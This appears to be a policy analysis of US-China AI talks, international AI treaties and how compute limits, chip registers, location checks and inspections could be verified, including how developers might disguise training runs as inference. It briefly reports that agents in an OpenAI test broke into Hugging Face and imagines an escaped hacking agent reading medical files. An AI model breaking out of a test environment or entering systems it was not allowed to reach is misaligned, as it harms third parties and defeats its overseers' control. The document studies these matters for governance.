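|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |

President Trump uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", a term he says makes the technology sound fake. The White House said he and Xi Jinping had agreed to use the new term (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026), but China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*). The difference probably matters little while both sides mean AI in general. It could cause trouble if an official later read "super intelligence" literally and decided that the term excluded an ordinary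 AI agent breaking into a server.

More seriously, the White House gave no starting date for the channel and did not specify which incidents would justify using it or what each side would disclose, as the Greek site InfoCom (2026) noted. Trump also told reporters that he was "not looking to open it up" while the United States was ahead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

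Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a broader agenda in November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*, citing The Hindu, gives a similar account. Exchanging test methods would be easier than exchanging models, though a good test of hacking ability can also help a developer train a model to hack better.

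Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reported that Bessent told CNBC they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, quoted Xi more generally on keeping AI under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. Neither article mentions a session of the AI dialogue, so it is unclear whether the exchange planned for November took place.

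Even a working channel would depend on developers reporting incidents to their governments, and it would leave out the other countries a run may involve, such as Malaysia and Israel in the worked example.

### Wider initiatives and their duties on testing

The United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. China had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization the month before. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from the China-based World Internet Conference, describes both and favours a system centred on the UN. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024.

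| Initiative | What it does | Duty concerning tests |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Experts summarise the evidence in reports | None |
| UN Global Dialogue | Governments and others discuss AI policy | None |
| Council of Europe convention | Binds states that ratify it, once it is in force for them | States must require testing before first use "where appropriate" |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | China's proposal for a body to coordinate development and governance | None in the proposal |

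Of these, only the convention has legal force, and its exclusions are wide. It generally doesn't cover research and development on systems not yet available for use, so, like the EU AI Act, it would leave out most of a developer's simulated runs. But the exclusion doesn't apply if testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A lawyer could argue that the convention therefore covers a hacking test mistakenly connected to the internet, since an escaped agent might read strangers' medical files.

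The convention also lets states exempt activities that protect national security, and gives them considerable freedom in how they deal with private companies that aren't acting for the state. The United States, Israel and the EU were among the first to sign, but signing alone doesn't oblige them to carry out its terms.

The World Internet Conference returned to the subject in November 2026 with *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, which calls for coordinated safety evaluations that produce comparable evidence, and for joint checks on whether developers keep their commitments. Its researchers found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries they examined had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. They also found weaknesses in exchanging information across borders and holding joint exercises. Contributors included Alibaba, Tencent and the University of Cambridge,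 so researchers in China and Europe agree on part of what is missing. The report doesn't examine military AI.

### Shared practice or a treaty

Those who prefer shared practice to a treaty for now can point to the 2025 exercise. If a treaty had required agents to pass 80% of a safety test, each party's result would have depended on its translators, benchmark and judge model, and a government could have met the standard by choosing a lenient judge. Institutes can correct a poor method within months, while states would have to renegotiate a treaty or, as in the Wassenaar Arrangement, persuade every member to accept a change. UK AISI and CAISI published their Kimi K3 results a week after the model's release, without asking for permission.

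Technical cooperation is also more politically feasible than a treaty. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA, and a treaty without the United States would not cover most of the leading developers. Technical cooperation has continued under his administration, although the US institute did not take part in the 2025 exercise.

The argument against relying on shared practice is that it doesn't cover the runs that are hardest to govern. The institutes' agent exercise used mostly public tasks, and its tools could do no damage. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were in OpenAI's own test, which included an unreleased model. Joint guidance wouldn't have required the company to tell anyone about that test, keep its logs or let an outsider check the network. Such guidance has even less influence over military runs. Voluntary testing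 also favours secretive developers, who can refuse every institute access to a model kept for internal use, while any institute can examine a model whose weights are published.

The first argument is strong against treaties that depend on a test score, but much weaker against duties that don't need one. A government can require a developer to keep records of its runs, and to report an agent's entry into a foreign system within days, without any agreed way of measuring how dangerous the agent is. If Washington and Beijing both did this, they would have information to exchange through their channel. Proposed binding limits on training would require much more, including ways to check what happens inside another country's data centres.

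## Draft treaties on compute and how they would be checked

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit organisation, has published a full draft treaty that would limit AI training and let inspectors into data centres. Its researchers believe that building superintelligence with present methods would probably cause human extinction. The treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose postponing superintelligence, possibly for decades, but accept that governments do not yet have the political will to sign.

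Before their draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) restated the institute's case in May 2026. The version that Scher and colleagues published in conference proceedings that year kept the same training limits.

### Limits in the MIRI draft

The draft limits the number of FLOP a developer may use in one training run.

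| FLOP in the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to $10^{22}$ | No report or approval |
| $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ | Report in advance, approval by inspectors, approved techniques only |
| More than $10^{24}$ | Prohibited |
| More than $10^{23}$, for further training of an existing model | Prohibited |

For a run in the middle band, the state would have to show an international technical body all the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing. The upper limit is deliberately low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train, so its developer could not lawfully repeat that run. The technical body could make exceptions for work such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

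States would also register every group of AI chips with more computing power or memory than 16 Nvidia H100s. Sixteen H100s fill two standard servers, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The threshold in BIS's November 2026 rule on rented chips is about 47 times as high. Within 120 days, each state would have to move the registered chips into declared facilities or place the buildings where they already are under monitoring. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely.

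The United States and China would initially be the only members of an Executive Council, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. The body's head could change a threshold in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research on better AI chips and on methods of training across scattered sites. Research for a specific application, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

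In a case Scher and colleagues considered, a company in one state employs someone in a second state who operates chips in a third, and all three states must prevent prohibited research. In the worked example, Malaysia would register the accelerators and the United States would be responsible for the developer. Israel would have to prevent prohibited research by the environment supplier even though the model ran elsewhere.

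### An inspection agency or a joint laboratory

A less restrictive treaty could create an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material in states that may use it for peaceful purposes. The AI agency would register large data centres and check what operators declared, without necessarily capping the size of training runs. In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported an international AI body similar to the IAEA. MIRI's researchers include a milder stage in their plan, in which the United States and China would notify each other of major training runs and exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential systems.

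States could also build advanced AI together. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* prefers Intelsat, the international satellite organisation founded in 1964, as a model. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks.) The proposed project would have a monopoly on developing AGI, in law or in practice, and would make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship.

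A joint laboratory is less restrictive than the MIRI draft because its members could keep training stronger models. They would still have to stop everyone else from doing so, which requires some of the same checks on chips. The inspection agency would require the least from states, but it could only report a dangerous run, not forbid it, unless its members later added limits.

### When practice in a simulation counts as training

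A treaty that limits training must specify whether the compute a model uses to practise in a simulated environment counts. In reinforcement learning, each complete attempt at a task is called an episode. The model generates episodes through inference, producing output while its weights stay the same, and the developer adjusts the weights afterwards.

Suppose a model uses $2 \times 10^{11}$ FLOP per token, a token being a word or part of a word. This is typical of a model that uses about 100 billion weights for each token, at two operations per weight. Ten million episodes of 100,000 tokens would need

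$$10^7 \times 10^5 \times (2 \times 10^{11}) = 2 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP}$$

Ten times as many episodes would need $2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Training on a token takes roughly three times as much compute as generating it, because the developer must also calculate how to change each weight. If the developer trains on every episode, the updates alone use $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP in the smaller run, well over MIRI's limit for an existing model, so the counting rule makes no difference.

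It makes a large difference if the developer keeps only the best 1% of episodes and discards the rest:

| Episodes | FLOP to generate them | FLOP to learn from the best 1% | If generation counts | If only learning counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $2 \times 10^{23}$ | $6 \times 10^{21}$ | Prohibited | No report needed |
| 100 million | $2 \times 10^{24}$ | $6 \times 10^{22}$ | Prohibited | Allowed with approval |

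The table uses the $10^{23}$ limit. According to the commentary, that limit is meant for models that predate the agreement. If a newer model had the $10^{24}$ limit instead, the developer could seek approval for the smaller run even if generation counted, but the larger run would still be illegal.

Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's weights, and they name reinforcement learning and self-play, in which a model practises against copies of itself. Generating episodes is an essential step in both, so it is better read as part of the training run. But the definition doesn't mention inference, so a developer could generate the episodes in October, store the transcripts, train on a selection in December, and describe the second step as ordinary training on an existing dataset. The draft mentions data generation as one of the methods behind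 leading models, but not in the definition of a training run.

The EU AI Act is clearer. Recital 111 counts computation for "synthetic data generation" before release, alongside pre-training and fine-tuning. The smaller run would use 2% of the Act's $10^{25}$ threshold and the larger one 20%. Passing the threshold brings extra duties, not a ban. Ansari writes that the threshold does not address inference. That is true of computation for users after release, but the recital's wording appears to cover practice episodes.

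An inspection agency without a cap would allow both runs and might only need to record them. A joint laboratory could carry out both itself, but its members would face MIRI's problem if they used a FLOP limit to restrict outside companies' runs.

A treaty could fix this by counting every episode a developer generates to train a model, including the ones it discards, but that purpose is hard to prove. A company may run a chatbot for customers and later train on their conversations. Counting all of that earlier inference could put a popular product over the limit by accident, while counting none of it would let a developer send simulated customers to the public service and train on the results. Tests raise the same problem, since the transcript of a test in a cyber range can become training data months later.

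A treaty could count episodes with simulated users or tasks and exclude conversations with real customers. Inspectors would then need records that distinguish the two, and the environment supplier may keep those records in another country.

### Chip registers

Under the MIRI draft, a state's register would list the location, type, quantity and connections of its chips, with serial numbers where available. The state would update it every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Inspectors could compare the register with manufacturers' sales records. If a server maker sold a company 5,000 accelerators and the state declared 3,000, the comparison would show 2,000 unaccounted for.

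Registers work best for new chips because few companies make them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print them. Taiwan's disputed status complicates a treaty led by China, but Taiwan already accepts IAEA inspections through an agreement with the agency and the United States, and the draft suggests a similar arrangement.

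A register misses chips that a state deliberately leaves out, especially if a domestic manufacturer made them. It is also less reliable for chips that changed hands several times before the treaty began. The methods are ordinary accounting and customs work, but no international register of AI chips exists. Malaysia's government has only promised a law requiring operators to report some of their chips, so it would have to start almost from nothing.

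### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

A location check shows whether a registered chip is still roughly where its owner says it is. In the version based on network delay, a trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a message. The chip signs a reply with a secret key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so if the reply returns after $t$ seconds, the chip's distance $d$ in kilometres satisfies

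$$d \le \frac{200{,}000 \times t}{2}$$

Suppose an operator claims that a chip is in Johor, just across the strait from Singapore. If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply within 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds to reply. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make the signal travel faster.

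A slow reply proves little, because congestion also causes delays, and a chip that never replies may be switched off. A skilled thief might extract the key and install it in a device near the landmark. The check also can't detect remote access, since a chip in Johor would pass even if a Chinese company were renting it.

Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, reports that the technique's developers have demonstrated it on Nvidia H100s. A demonstration on machines whose operators cooperated is still some way from a system that can resist a government. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chip mechanisms able to withstand competent states would take two to five years to develop.

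The US Chip Security Act would require some kind of check on exported chips without a treaty. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists periodic audits at the buyer's site, certification by American companies that keep control of the chips, replies from chips to a landmark server, and other mechanisms the Commerce Secretary chooses. The Secretary could therefore comply without requiring any chip to report its location.

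*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee approved in March 2026. The bill gives the department up to a year after enactment to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise visits, so a smuggler could prepare for them. The criticism is sound, although the department could choose to make the audits unannounced.

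The Semiconductor Industry Association, Nvidia's trade group, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" that month. Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing and wants the bill to pass. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

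The House committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). In November, the Korea Times reported that the Senate had included the measure in its annual defence bill and that the Trump administration had not endorsed the measure (*US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). On 3 December, the last senator whose consent the sponsors needed agreed to keep it in the final defence package (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*). Congress still had to pass the package, as it has every year for half a century.

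### Inspectors on site

Inspectors stationed at a data centre can count the chips, seal the racks and notice new cables. The IAEA already does similar work at nuclear sites, where it uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, but no international body has done it in AI data centres. A chip count also doesn't show what the chips have already been used to compute.

Under the MIRI draft, a state with credible evidence of a violation could request a challenge inspection of an undeclared site. The host country would have to grant access within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. These measures partly address Rehman's concern that smugglers could move chips before an audit. They wouldn't stop an operator from deleting the records of a simulation, which may take only minutes.

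The voting rule is a more serious weakness. The Executive Council must approve each challenge inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council votes against it. No state had requested a challenge inspection under that convention by 2025, so its rule is untested.

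The IAEA's experience with North Korea shows the limit of any right to inspect. In 1993 the agency asked to inspect two sites there after receiving intelligence about undeclared plutonium. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Other governments still learned from the request that something was wrong.

### Monitoring what the chips do

Chips training a large model together usually have to exchange data constantly, while chips answering users' questions (inference) exchange much less. Inspectors could therefore tell the two apart by measuring network traffic and power use, or install slow cables that permit inference but make large-scale training impractical.

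Simulation undermines this method. Practice episodes can run independently, so slow cables hardly delay them, and from outside the traffic looks like that of a chatbot serving customers. In the smaller run above, a developer could generate ten million episodes on monitored chips and declare the work as customer service. It could then train on the best 1% using 16 H100s, too few to require registration. If the model fitted in their memory, this would take less than five days at the speed assumed in the draft.

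Inspectors could instead ask operators to declare every job and then repeat some of them. This is easier for simulations than it first seems. If the developer keeps a log of everything the environment sent, inspectors can give a copy of the model the same inputs and compare its outputs. They don't need the supplier's environment. At about four bytes per token, the text of all ten million episodes would take up four terabytes, which fits on one hard disk. (Screenshots would need far more.)

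If 1% of the steps in the log were false, a random sample of 500 would contain at least one with a probability of

$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 0.99$$

Sampling finds false entries but not missing ones, so inspectors would also have to check that the declared jobs account for all the time the chips were running. And they couldn't tell from a genuine log whether the patient in a conversation was real or simulated. To find out, they might need the Israeli supplier's records, and therefore Israel's cooperation.

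Ansari rated 20 methods of governing inference and found that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use. None was adequate against a capable state running the model itself. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of them and agreed on five; the disagreements made the other two methods look less ready. Cloud companies can monitor ordinary customers today, but a treaty between rival governments would need methods that don't yet exist in reliable form.

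### Objections to a treaty

Inspectors would see the code and data that companies and armies most want to hide. Under the MIRI draft, they could not remove storage devices, and sensitive facilities could have more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. Those rules reduce the risk of theft, but an expert can remember an important technique without copying a file. The rules also create a gap at military sites, where a secret project is most likely. A foreign inspector who views German patient records in a training set may also cause a data transfer that the GDPR restricts.

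Other critics expect states to cheat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with around 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000. On their assumptions, 1,000 H100s would reach the $10^{24}$ limit in 12 days. They therefore combine several imperfect methods, including protection and asylum for whistleblowers. A hidden project needs staff, and some of them may talk. A party could respond to a violation with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. Such a threat might deter a small country, but it is much less believable against the United States or China, and a mistaken strike could start a war.

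The draft would also stop useful research. Scher and colleagues reply that specialised medical and industrial AI could continue, but this doesn't cover much of the work in simulated environments, where developers usually train general-purpose models for particular jobs. A new method that helps an agent learn billing faster in a mock hospital could also improve an agent learning to hack. The technical body would have to decide such cases one at a time.

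Better algorithms could weaken any fixed limit on compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP would achieve what took $2.4 \times 10^{26}$ at the start. They would therefore restrict research as well as compute, though this would sacrifice more useful work and is the hardest part to check. They propose interviews and auditors inside high-risk organisations, but concede that a few researchers with common hardware might escape notice.

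Models can also become more capable without further training. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains increasingly come from refining models after their initial training and letting them use more compute while answering. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough that running them would substantially speed up the creation of superintelligence. They warn that once models are that capable, governments will have to control inference too, with more intrusive monitoring. Developers have released stronger models since that assessment.

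### Calls for verification and the American refusal

Some of the checking methods would be useful without a treaty, and people in the industry have asked for them. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" called for verification tools in July 2026. In September, Dario Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the Indian news agency ANI.

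Evaluators who work inside a company can see a run as it happens, including the simulated environment and the episodes the company discards. But they depend on the company's continued consent, and Beijing would learn little from their presence at Anthropic unless it trusted them.

President Trump has refused to slow AI development, saying late in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. The Associated Press also reported his vow never to "stifle" the technology. The AI dialogue he agreed with Xi Jinping that month contains no limit on training. The MIRI draft would give the United States one of the two vetoes, so the treaty could not operate if a president objected.

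Companies and research institutes could still test the tools. An evaluator at a developer's offices could try to count the compute used in a simulated run from its logs, then compare the result with the chips' records.
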